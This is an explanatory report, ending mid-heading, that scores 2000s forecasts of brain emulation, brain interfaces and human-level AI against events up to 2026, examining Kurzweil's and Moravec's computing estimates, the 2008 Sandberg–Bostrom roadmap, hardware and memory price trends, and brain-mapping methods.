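# How the 2000s forecasts about brain emulation, brain interfaces and human-level AI turned out

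## What was forecast, and how the forecasts are scored here

Between about 1999 and 2010, some futurists, engineers, neuroscientists and AI researchers forecast dates for three technologies. The first was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in enough detail for a computer model to reproduce its working. The second was the brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the nervous system to control a machine, or sends signals into the nervous system. The third was human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Some forecasters extended price trends in computing, some drew up engineering plans or pointed to clinical trials, and some just gave their own judgement. Many of their dates have now passed, so events up to December 2026 can show which kinds of evidence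 deserved trust.

Few of these people treated the three hopes as separate. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil put them into one argument in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). It starts from hardware: by around 2020, he expected, a $1,000 computer would match the processing power of the human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He thought hardware necessary but not sufficient. For the software he proposed to copy the brain, by slicing a frozen one very thinly and recording every neuron and connection, and he expected people to have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. He also imagined microscopic robots that would scan a living brain from inside its capillaries. Later versions would send signals back to the neurons, and at that point the scanner has become an interface. (He expected neural implants to improve memory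 and thinking in the 2020s.)

Others made the link more loosely. The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, thought computing power was already unlikely to be the obstacle to AGI. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) looked to neuroscience for hints about which algorithms to try, such as the evidence that brains learn from reward much as some computer programs do. This didn't require scanning a brain, and he doubted that research on the cortex would help AGI much within five years. Roco and Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation edited a 2002 report based on the idea that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would advance together. CNET reported that they expected "direct broadband interfaces between our minds and machines" within 20 years.

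If computing gets cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil assumed, his dates for all three hopes will probably be too early. Ten forecasts based on one argument therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent tests.

### Brains, maps and copies

A neuron is a nerve cell. It sends signals to other cells along a fibre called the axon and receives them mainly through branches called dendrites. A synapse is a junction where one neuron signals to another. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them.

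Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how researchers map a brain's wiring. They chemically fix a dead animal's brain, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each cell from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Google, the research campus HHMI Janelia and other partners recently made such a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) present on Google's behalf in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. Electron microscopy picks up little of the chemistry that sets how strong a synapse is or how readily a cell fires. As a result, much of the network's behaviour cannot be predicted from the wiring alone.

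That gap is one reason to distinguish simulation from emulation. In their technical report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) use "simulation" for a model that mimics a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also mimics the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of detail. In their mathematical version, a system has a state x(t) that changes in response to inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state give the same outputs within a tolerance. It is an emulation only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains probably fail this strict test because they very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow. Sandberg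 and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

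Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, from an individual emulation, which resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. Someone could in principle build a generic human brain model from averages over many people, without copying anyone in particular. Forecasters often conflated the two kinds, and their readers did so even more.

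After the release of the male fruit fly map, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault felt he had to write that "we have not uploaded flies". Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The virtual fly playing Beat Saber had overlearned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

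### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's report is the most detailed forecast of brain emulation from the period. It grew out of a workshop that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held on 26 and 27 May 2007, with invited experts in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology. The workshop covered the engineering needed to scan a brain, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model, but not philosophy or social consequences.

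Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how the brain as a whole produces intelligence. A complete inventory of the parts, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough. This depends on what they call scale separation, which means that details below a certain size don't matter for behaviour at larger scales, much as programmers can ignore the electric currents inside a chip. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such cut-off.

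The roadmap considers where the cut-off might lie using a set of levels adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala brought to the workshop. From level 5 down to level 10, each level includes everything in the previous level and adds something.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas and the links between them |
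| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Each neuron's firing and each synapse's changing state |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds the way proteins assemble |
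| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds their location inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Adds the positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models near the top of the table need little computing power but require an understanding of the mind that nobody had in 2008, while those near the bottom rely on well-understood physics but may need an impossible amount of computing power.

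An informal poll of the attendees gave levels 4 to 6 as the apparent consensus. Two participants were more hopeful about higher-level (more abstract) models. Two others suspected that early emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9, although mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that level 4 is the minimum needed to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and that fully accounting for ion channels and proteins probably takes level 6 or deeper. The poll is weak evidence, because the report thanks only thirteen participants by name and people who accept an invitation to a workshop on brain emulation are unlikely to be typical neuroscientists. The range is also wide, since by the roadmap's estimates a level 6 model needs ten million times the computing speed of a level 4 model.

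Sandberg and Bostrom based their main dated forecast on these levels and the trend in computing prices. They concluded that if electrophysiological models are enough, human brain emulation should be possible "before mid-century", and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. They were less sure than Kurzweil that brain emulation, brain interfaces and human-level AI belonged together. They thought that understanding the brain might well lead to AI, and that powerful AI might speed up neuroscience, but that human-level AI could also arrive first and remove much of the reason for emulating anyone. They discussed neural interfaces mostly as a source of test data.

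The 2008 roadmap was presented as a first draft. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, one of the participants, went further in an interview, MIRI's *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014). He said those involved largely agreed that it was not a roadmap at all, because it set out no concrete plan. He complained that it dealt almost entirely with recording structure and passed over system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. This seems a fair criticism of the emphasis, though the roadmap does list inferring function from scans among its main uncertainties. Follow-up was slow. The organisers of Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) knew of no comprehensive evaluation since 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues supplied one in 2025, and a group at Carboncopies is updating the roadmap.

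### Which forecasts count, and the verdicts

A forecast counts here if it was published from 1999 to 2010, states or implies a date, and can be shown to be true or false by events. Roco and Bainbridge's 2002 forecast of "20 years", for example, was due in 2022. Forecasts that machines will be conscious do not qualify, because Kurzweil acknowledges that no objective test could settle the question. Statements from just before 1999 or just after 2010 count only if they restate or test a forecast made in that period, as Koene's interview does.

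Each forecast gets one of five verdicts:

- **Held on time:** it came true in or close to the due year.
- **Held early:** it came true clearly before then.
- **Held late:** it came true after the due date, but by December 2026.
- **Failed:** the due date has passed and the forecast is still false.
- **Not yet due:** the due date lies after 2026.

When this report scores a forecast as "held late", it always states how many years late. Forecasters tend to score themselves more leniently. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counts predictions for 2009 as "essentially correct" if he thinks they are only a few years away, arguing that he had specified decades, not years. That may be reasonable for readers interested in the general direction of technology, but it doesn't much help those who want to know when something will happen.

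Errors in forecasts of quantities such as computing speed are most naturally measured in powers of ten. A forecast of 10^18 operations per second is off by one power of ten if the machine reaches 10^17. Multiplying this error by the decade time, the number of years the quantity takes to grow tenfold, converts it to years. With a decade time of five years, an error of one power of ten equals five years.

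The forecaster's reasoning is judged separately from the forecast. If software matched human intelligence by 2029 but nobody had reverse-engineered a brain to write it, Kurzweil would have been right about the date but wrong about how it would happen. It would then be a mistake to trust the same reasoning for a date in brain scanning.

### Vague words, bundled claims and selective memory

Vague wording lets a forecaster and a critic both claim to be right about the same facts. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional computer chips would be in common use by 2009. When challenged in January 2010, he replied that "many if not most" semiconductors were already three-dimensional. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, disputed this later that year in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. He cited a market survey projecting that even by 2015, 3D devices would make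 up only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest. By October Kurzweil had narrowed the claim to most chips of two kinds, image sensors and tiny mechanical devices. When a verdict depends on a word like "common", a fair scorer uses its ordinary meaning and reports the figures.

A compound forecast joins several claims, so part of it can come true while the whole fails. In a talk in February 2005, Kurzweil said that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothing and surroundings, images would go straight to the retina to give full-immersion virtual reality, and people would interact with virtual personalities. Even if five independent claims are each 80% likely, all five will come true only about a third of the time. It is better to score the parts separately and to give no credit for a part that was already true. Rennie points out that if "disappear" just means that phones and other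 small devices take over a computer's jobs, that had happened before Kurzweil spoke.

People also tend to remember only the striking hits or misses. The blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that looked wrong, and Kurzweil objected that he had made 108 in that book. His objection is fair, since seven misses mean little without a total, but his total also changed. By October he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. One contributor to *Assessing Kurzweil*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that Kurzweil and an outside scorer, Stuart Armstrong, had divided the text into predictions at different points. A percentage is therefore meaningful only alongside the list of predictions used to calculate it.

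### Forecasts that are not yet due

It is too early to judge some of the most important forecasts. The forecast of human brain emulation "before mid-century" has until about 2050. Legg gave 2025 as his single most likely year for roughly human-level AI, but his 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. In 2026, we can check only whether the intermediate steps have happened. Legg gave a clear one when he predicted that the fastest supercomputers would reach about 10^18 FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) by 2020. Sandberg and Bostrom listed a series of steps, including a demonstration that scans reveal function, an automated process for turning a tissue sample into a working model, and then emulations of a worm or another simple animal, an insect or snail, a mouse and a larger mammal.

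Missing an intermediate step that everything later depends on makes the final forecast date less likely to be met, but a step that arrives on time may be only weak evidence that the harder ones will too. The roadmap explains that large markets drive progress in computing, whereas tasks such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or inferring function from images had few researchers and weak funding, and were the hardest to forecast.

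Progress in brain emulation need not be steady. Sandberg and Bostrom reasoned that if computing power turned out to be the last obstacle, the world would see emulations of steadily more complex animals and have time to prepare. If the last obstacle were scanning resolution, interpreting the scans or modelling neurons, computers would already be powerful enough, and progress from simple animals to complex ones could be quick. In that case, the lack of emulated mice in 2026 would be weaker evidence against a date of 2050 than it first appears.

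## Forecasts from computing trends

The most mechanical way to date these technologies was hardware extrapolation, which means extending a past trend in computing speed or price to the level that seems necessary. The forecaster first estimates how many operations per second a brain needs (N). Next comes a price trend: a dollar buys P operations per second in some starting year, and ten times as many after each decade time of D years. With a budget of B dollars, the forecast date is then

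starting year + D × log10(N / (B × P)).

A tenfold error in N moves the date by only D years, so forecasters could work with rough estimates of the brain. They needed a more accurate estimate of D, because an error there stretches or shrinks the whole wait. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that even underestimating the brain a thousandfold would delay his dates by only about eight years, which assumes a decade time of less than three years. At the rate AI chips became cheaper between 2023 and 2025, the delay would be about 17 years.

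### How much computing a brain needs

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out how much computing power it would take to match the brain by comparing the retina with robot vision programs, which do a similar job. The retina is the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that it makes about a million detections of edges or motion, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 10^14. He repeated this figure in a 1999 book.

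As a check, he pointed to Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated it at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check because he had no independent evidence for the thirtieth. In an earlier estimate for the brain, which he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13.

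Kurzweil got his figure of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. In 2005 he put more weight on Moravec's kind of argument. Software that locates sounds as well as people do needed about 10^11 calculations per second. That task occupies at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10^14. A simulation of part of the cerebellum gave an estimate of 10^15. Kurzweil then adopted 10^16 to be conservative. He thought uploading a particular person might require 10^19, because modeling each signal at a connection properly would take about 1,000 calculations.

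Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing requirements from the number of parts in a model and how often the computer must update them. At the spiking-network level, they assume 10^15 synapses, each needing 10 operations at each of 1,000 time-steps a second. They give the total as 10^18 FLOPS, but those numbers multiply to 10^19, so the published requirement looks ten times too low on their own assumptions. At the electrophysiology level, they divide the neurons into 10^15 compartments, short stretches of cell with their own voltage. With 1,000 operations per compartment at each of 10,000 time-steps a second, the total is 10^22 FLOPS.

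An appendix to the roadmap gives a much lower figure, 1.2 × 10^18, for a very similar model with the same number of compartments. This figure allows 1,200 operations per compartment but isn't multiplied to account for repeating them many times a second. Neurons change over milliseconds, so 10^22 is more believable. The appendix also collects other people's estimates, which range from about 10^12 to 10^28.

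Much of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Moravec asked how much computing power efficient programs would need to do the brain's job, and he accepted that his allowance of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron was probably too little to simulate a neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom asked how much it would take to simulate the brain's parts. A machine that meets Moravec's estimate could therefore be powerful enough for human-level AI, if someone had the software, but far too weak for whole brain emulation.

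### The roadmap's dates

For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom worked out the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough memory and speed, assuming the trends continued. These dates are for hardware only. The last column below corrects what looks like a mistake in the column before it.

| Level | Memory, terabytes | Memory date | Speed, FLOPS | Commodity date | Supercomputer date | Supercomputer date, corrected |
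|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | 50 | Already in 2008 | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| 4. Spiking network | 8,000 | 2019 | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10,000 | 2019 | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^6 | 2029 | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^7 | 2034 | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 | 2056 |

The commodity dates are based on the prices of ordinary computers. Instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold every 5.6 years. Floating-point speed had grown a little more slowly, so the roadmap assumes that floating-point speed per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years. Its direct measurement was noisier and gave 7.7 years, which would have moved the 2042 date to about 2050.

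For supercomputers, the roadmap relies on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of machines by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves large sets of equations. Speeds on the list had grown tenfold every 3.7 years. The starting point was Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory that reached one petaflop (10^15 FLOPS) in 2008 and cost about $100 million.

Sandberg and Bostrom seem to have calculated the supercomputer dates as if Roadrunner, which reached a petaflop in 2008, had cost $1 million. An exaflop (10^18 FLOPS) is a thousand times more, and at 3.7 years per tenfold increase it would arrive in 2019, the date in the table. The other rows fit the same starting point. But their own price formula, a few pages later, starts at 10.26 million FLOPS per dollar in 2008 and reaches 10^18 FLOPS for $1 million in about the middle of 2026. They also say to subtract 11.1 years for a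 project with $1 billion to spend, which moves the exaflop machine from 2019 to 2008. At Roadrunner's price, $1 billion would have bought about a hundredth of an exaflop that year.

The error makes every date in the column a little over seven years too early. It doesn't overturn the roadmap's main conclusion, because the corrected date for electrophysiology is still 2041. On the commodity trend, a billion-dollar project would reach that level in 2049, just before mid-century.

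The commodity trend predicts that a billion dollars would buy an exaflop in about 2023, 19.1 years before 2042. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier*, its $600 million supercomputer Frontier ran at 1.1 exaflops on 27 May 2022, so the forecast was on time and the machine cost less than the forecast assumed. The corrected supercomputer formula would have put a machine of Frontier's price and speed in 2016, six years too early. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reports that China had several machines of this class that it did not submit to the ranking, so Frontier may not have been the first and the exact date is uncertain.

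Speed per dollar grew about 180-fold in the 14 years from Roadrunner to Frontier, or tenfold every 6.2 years. That is very close to the roadmap's commodity figure and much slower than the 3.7-year trend. That trend was probably faster because it measured speed alone. Part of the growth in speed came from governments paying for bigger machines, which doesn't increase speed per dollar.

When the roadmap came out, it was far from certain that an exaflop machine could be built. Engineers at Oak Ridge worried about reliability, moving data fast enough, and splitting a problem into a billion pieces when their record was about 100,000, but they worried most about power. With the technology of 2009, an exaflop machine would have needed billions of watts, and its electricity would have cost about $600 million a year. After Intel cancelled a chip that the laboratory was counting on, the engineers took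 a risk on graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies had developed for computer games. Frontier, the laboratory's exaflop machine, uses about 30 megawatts. The commodity forecast came true partly because supercomputers adopted a commodity part. Sandberg and Bostrom had noted that cheap graphics hardware might change their estimates by several powers of ten, but they did not adjust their dates for it.

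The supercomputer column looks much better if it is read as a forecast for the largest machine in the world, whatever its price. It forecast an exaflop for 2019, and the first exaflop machine arrived three years late, in 2022. The gap has since widened. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the leader's speed in November 2026 as 2.198 exaflops. The 3.7-year trend would have produced about 100 exaflops by then, so the leading machine is more than six years behind the forecast.

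The slowdown is worse lower down the list. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a brain emulation project could count on having a machine like the 500th on the list, which would cost around $10 million. Their formula, which only makes sense in millions of FLOPS, gives about 500 petaflops for late 2026. The 500th machine on the new list reaches 2.857 petaflops, according to 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, which puts it nearly nine years behind the formula. Only 27 of the 500 machines were new, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993, and the organisers think that much of the new hardware is going into AI clusters instead. The ranking has therefore become a poor guide to how much computing the world is building.

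### Memory

The spiking-network level needs 8,000 terabytes of memory because Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes for each of 10^15 synapses, four to record what it connects to and four for its changing state. For $1 million to buy that much memory by 2019, the price had to fall to 12.5 cents per gigabyte. They expected this because working memory per dollar had grown tenfold every 4.8 years.

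That forecast failed. Ordinary desktop memory sold for roughly $3 to $5 a gigabyte in 2019, about thirty times the predicted 12.5 cents, so the forecast would still be wrong even if those prices were off by a large margin. Memory has not come near the predicted price since, and in 2026 it became scarce as AI data centres bought up the supply.

Kurzweil had an easier target of 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes. He guessed that an expert masters about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge in a field, that this is 1% of what a person knows, and that each chunk takes a million bits. He expected 1.25 terabytes to cost $1,000 by around 2018, a price he took from the semiconductor industry's roadmap. At 2019 prices it would have cost about four to six times as much, so this forecast also failed, but by much less.

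For emulation at the spiking-network level, memory may have been a more serious obstacle than processing speed, although almost everyone paid more attention to speed and the roadmap names it as the more serious of the two. In 2019 the memory would have cost at least $24 million at desktop prices, and memory prices fell more slowly than the roadmap assumed. The roadmap also found that memory access times took 18.9 years to improve tenfold, which meant that capacity was growing faster than access was speeding up. It suggested that emulations might need many small processors, each with its own memory.

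### Kurzweil's thousand-dollar brain

Kurzweil's best-known hardware forecast, from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, was that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain by 2019. He put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, so the forecast required 2 × 10^13 calculations per second per dollar. This was twenty times the 10^12 per dollar in the roadmap's optimistic column for the same year, and that column already assumed a starting price for computing that was a hundred times too low.

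He defended such numbers with what he called the law of accelerating returns. He claimed that in any evolutionary process, including technology, each advance helps produce the next, so the pace keeps rising. In Scientific American he wrote that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966, and was now doubling every year. On this view, a forecast of ordinary exponential growth is too pessimistic, because the growth rate is itself rising.

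*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, has a mathematical version. Let V be the computing power that a given sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these make W grow exponentially. He then adds that the resources going into computing, N, also grow exponentially, so that

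dW/dt = c × N × W, with N = e^(kt).

Apart from a constant factor, the solution is W = W0 × exp((c/k) × e^(kt)), an exponential inside an exponential. The mathematics is correct, but it only works out the consequences of the assumptions. The equations assume that a unit of knowledge produces as much improvement in 2025 as it did in 1925, and they don't account for ideas becoming harder to find or for a device reaching a physical limit.

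Kurzweil fitted a curve of this shape to the computers of the twentieth century. For calculations per second per $1,000, it is

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

The curve gives 10^−5 in 1900 and about 2.5 × 10^9 in 2000, and it reaches 10^16 in 2023. An ordinary exponential through the same two endpoints grows tenfold every 6.9 years and reaches 10^16 in about 2046. The bend in the curve therefore brings the date forward by more than twenty years. Sandberg and Bostrom found tenfold growth every 6.7 years in the data from Kurzweil's 1999 book, which is close to the ordinary exponential's rate.

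Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* doesn't commit to one date. Its chart of computing growth has personal computers reaching 10^16 calculations per second in 2025. Kurzweil then moves this forward to around 2020 by counting special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet. He thought the chips could improve value a thousandfold and the idle computers by another factor of 100 to 1,000. He also wrote that by 2030 it would take about 1,000 human brains to match $1,000 of computing, or 10^19 calculations per second. AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, cites another page of the book for 10^17 in the early 2030s, which is a hundred times lower for nearly the same date.

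His forecast for supercomputers was much more accurate. He expected one to reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

### What a dollar really bought

Measured prices didn't follow the bend. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, studied 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic took 8.2 years to grow tenfold. For the GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, it took 6.9 years, although part of the difference may reflect researchers choosing better chips. Both rates are slower than the roadmap's commodity trend.

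Growth has been faster since. Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, a rate that would increase it tenfold about every 5.8 years. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), still showed 49% a year in November 2026. This is roughly half as fast as Kurzweil's curve requires for the 2020s.

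How far the forecasts missed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits. AI chips mostly work with 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and move less data, so a chip can do many more operations per second. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that special number formats for AI brought gains on top of the general trend in 16-bit speed. Chip companies also made 64-bit arithmetic a lower priority over this period.

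Epoch AI handles this by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^12 of these "bit-operations" per second. Dividing by 16 gives about 9 × 10^10 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and dividing by 4 gives 3.5 × 10^11 at 4-bit precision on chips that support it. Frontier's price works out to 1.8 × 10^9 operations per second per dollar at 64-bit precision. The table shows how many times more computing per dollar each forecast required.

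| Forecast | Needed per dollar | Shortfall at 64-bit (Frontier, 2022) | Shortfall at 16-bit (AI chips, end of 2025) | Shortfall at 4-bit (AI chips, end of 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10^14 for $1,000 in the 2020s | 10^11 | 55 times | 1.1 times | None |
| Roadmap: 10^18 for $1 million by 2019 | 10^12 | 550 times | 11 times | 3 times |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10^16 for $1,000 by 2020–2025 | 10^13 | 5,500 times | 110 times | 29 times |
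| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 by 2019 | 2 × 10^13 | 11,000 times | 230 times | 57 times |

The columns differ in more than precision. Frontier's price covers a whole working machine and its speed was measured, whereas the AI figures use the price of the chip alone and the maximum speed on its data sheet. Frontier is also more than three years older. The table's prices are not adjusted for inflation, which has roughly halved the value of a dollar since 1999, but adjusting them would not make either of Kurzweil's forecasts correct.

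Both forecasts failed at every precision. If prices keep improving at 49% a year, $1,000 of AI chips will reach 2 × 10^16 operations per second in about 2036 at 4-bit precision and 2039 at 16-bit, about 17 to 20 years late. These figures already include the special-purpose chips he hoped would speed things up, since AI chips are largely that kind of hardware.

In a later answer on his website, Kurzweil described 10^14 as the figure he had derived for the brain, and 10^16 as the top of a conservative range. By the lower figure, $1,000 bought roughly enough computing to match a brain by the end of 2025. But judging his forecasts by that figure would be too generous, because he attached the dates to 2 × 10^16 and 10^16 when he made them. At recent rates, a hundredfold improvement in computing per dollar takes more than eleven years.

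Moravec used 10^14 from the start, and his forecast allowed a whole decade. It came true on time, at least for low-precision arithmetic. At 64-bit precision, it had not come true by 2022 and probably won't by 2030. Low precision seems the fairer standard for his forecast, since he wanted efficient programs for jobs such as vision, which AI chips now run.

The precision a brain emulation would need is less clear. The roadmap's memory figures allow one byte, or 8 bits, for each changing quantity, whereas its speed figures come partly from Linpack. Synapses are noisy, so 8 bits might be enough to store their state. Updating that state is harder, because an 8-bit number may round away changes of less than one part in 256 during a time-step, and after thousands of steps the model could go badly wrong. An emulation would probably need a mixture of precisions, and nobody can say what mixture until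 someone has a working model.

At the recent rate of growth, AI chips would meet the roadmap's target of 10^18 operations for $1 million in about 2028 at 4-bit precision and 2032 at 16-bit. The roadmap's 2042 date for commodity computers could therefore be ten years too late. Supercomputers missed its 2019 date, even under the most favorable way of counting operations.

Counting low-precision operations also raises the estimated speed of the largest machines. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest known AI data centre, in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 does about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so the total is about 1.5 × 10^21. That is well above the roadmap's old supercomputer trend and about a seventh of its requirement for electrophysiology. But the chips alone would cost nearly $40 billion at 2025 prices, and a brain model would have to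 pass signals between them many times a second, which may leave much of that speed unused.

### Curves and mechanisms

Chips kept gaining transistors after 2005, but computing failed to accelerate, largely because Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, ended. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), V the voltage and f the switching frequency. Under Dennard scaling, halving a transistor's length and width halves C and lets engineers halve V and double f, so each transistor uses a quarter of the power. Four transistors then fit in the space of one, and the chip runs twice as fast without getting hotter.

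This stopped in the mid-2000s, because transistors leak too much current at very low voltages. If V stays the same while everything else shrinks as before, each transistor still uses the same power, so the same area gives off four times the heat. Chipmakers responded by holding clock speeds roughly steady and putting more processors on each chip. The extra processors help only with work that programmers can split into parallel pieces.

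The programmer Dan Luu argues that Kurzweil should have seen this coming. Luu followed the chip industry's roadmaps at the time, and recalls that engineers widely expected the end of Dennard scaling and that even undergraduate courses covered it. He attributes the apparent acceleration around 2000 to companies racing to beat a target curve the industry had published, and says engineers knew this could not last. In Luu's view, Kurzweil looked at the shape of the trend without considering what produced it, and picked data points that made it curve upwards.

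Kurzweil doesn't seem to have answered Luu directly, but he had long had a reply to this sort of criticism. In *Where will technology lead us?*, a talk from March 2002, Kurzweil (2002) said he had plotted 49 computing devices from the past century, and that growth had continued through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. If each technology gives way to another when it reaches its limits, the limits of silicon need not stop that growth, and he expected three-dimensional computing to come next. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that Kurzweil had invented the law behind this confidence.

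Moravec made the same case more concretely. He recalled that in the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that chips were near their limits because of heat, interference between closely packed wires and the wavelength of light used in manufacturing. Other engineers then solved these problems with ideas that had been in laboratories for years. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, he expected new devices such as single-electron transistors to be ready when the industry needed them.

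This argument has some merit. Computing did get much cheaper after the warnings, and a forecaster who expected a halt because of them would have done worse than Moravec. But the replacements he and Kurzweil expected did not take over. AI data centres still use silicon integrated circuits, and most of the improvement came from smaller transistors, parallel designs and less precise arithmetic.

Luu's charge that Kurzweil ignored the mechanism is also a little too strong. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil explained that power rises with the square of the voltage, and that many slower processors run cooler than one fast one. He noted that Intel was already moving to several processors per chip. He described well what would happen, but he treated it as a reason the trend would continue and did not change his dates. He didn't ask whether parallel computing would deliver the same growth in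 speed per dollar. A history of one technology replacing another may be decent evidence that computing will keep getting cheaper, but it doesn't show whether the decade time will be three years or eight.

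## Forecasts from an engineering roadmap: scanning and mapping brains

Sandberg and Bostrom could estimate when sufficient computing hardware would be available by extending a price trend. They had no comparable trend for scanning, so they divided it into parts, such as slicing, imaging and tracing, and asked how far the best existing method for each fell short of what a human brain would need. This can show which parts already work, but it gives a date only if someone also knows how quickly the weak parts will improve.

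### How researchers map brain tissue

After fixing the tissue, researchers stain it with osmium and other heavy metals, which make cell membranes stand out under an electron microscope. They then embed the tissue in resin so it is hard enough to cut, and use a diamond knife to shave off sections about 30 to 50 nanometres thick, roughly a two-thousandth of the width of a human hair.

Electron microscopes come in two main kinds. A transmission microscope sends electrons through a section and captures many pixels at once. A scanning microscope sweeps a beam over the surface and builds the image pixel by pixel. Some scanning methods image the top of a tissue block and then cut or burn that layer away. This avoids handling fragile sections, but researchers get only one chance to image each layer.

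Software then aligns the images, because cutting distorts and shifts the sections. Next, it groups the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that belong to the same cell, a step called segmentation. It also looks for synapses, which usually appear as a cluster of tiny sacs next to a dark thickening of the membrane.

Human proofreaders then look for split errors, where the software has broken one cell into pieces, and merge errors, where it has joined two cells. A single mistake near the base of an axon can assign thousands of synapses to the wrong neuron.

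### What the roadmap required

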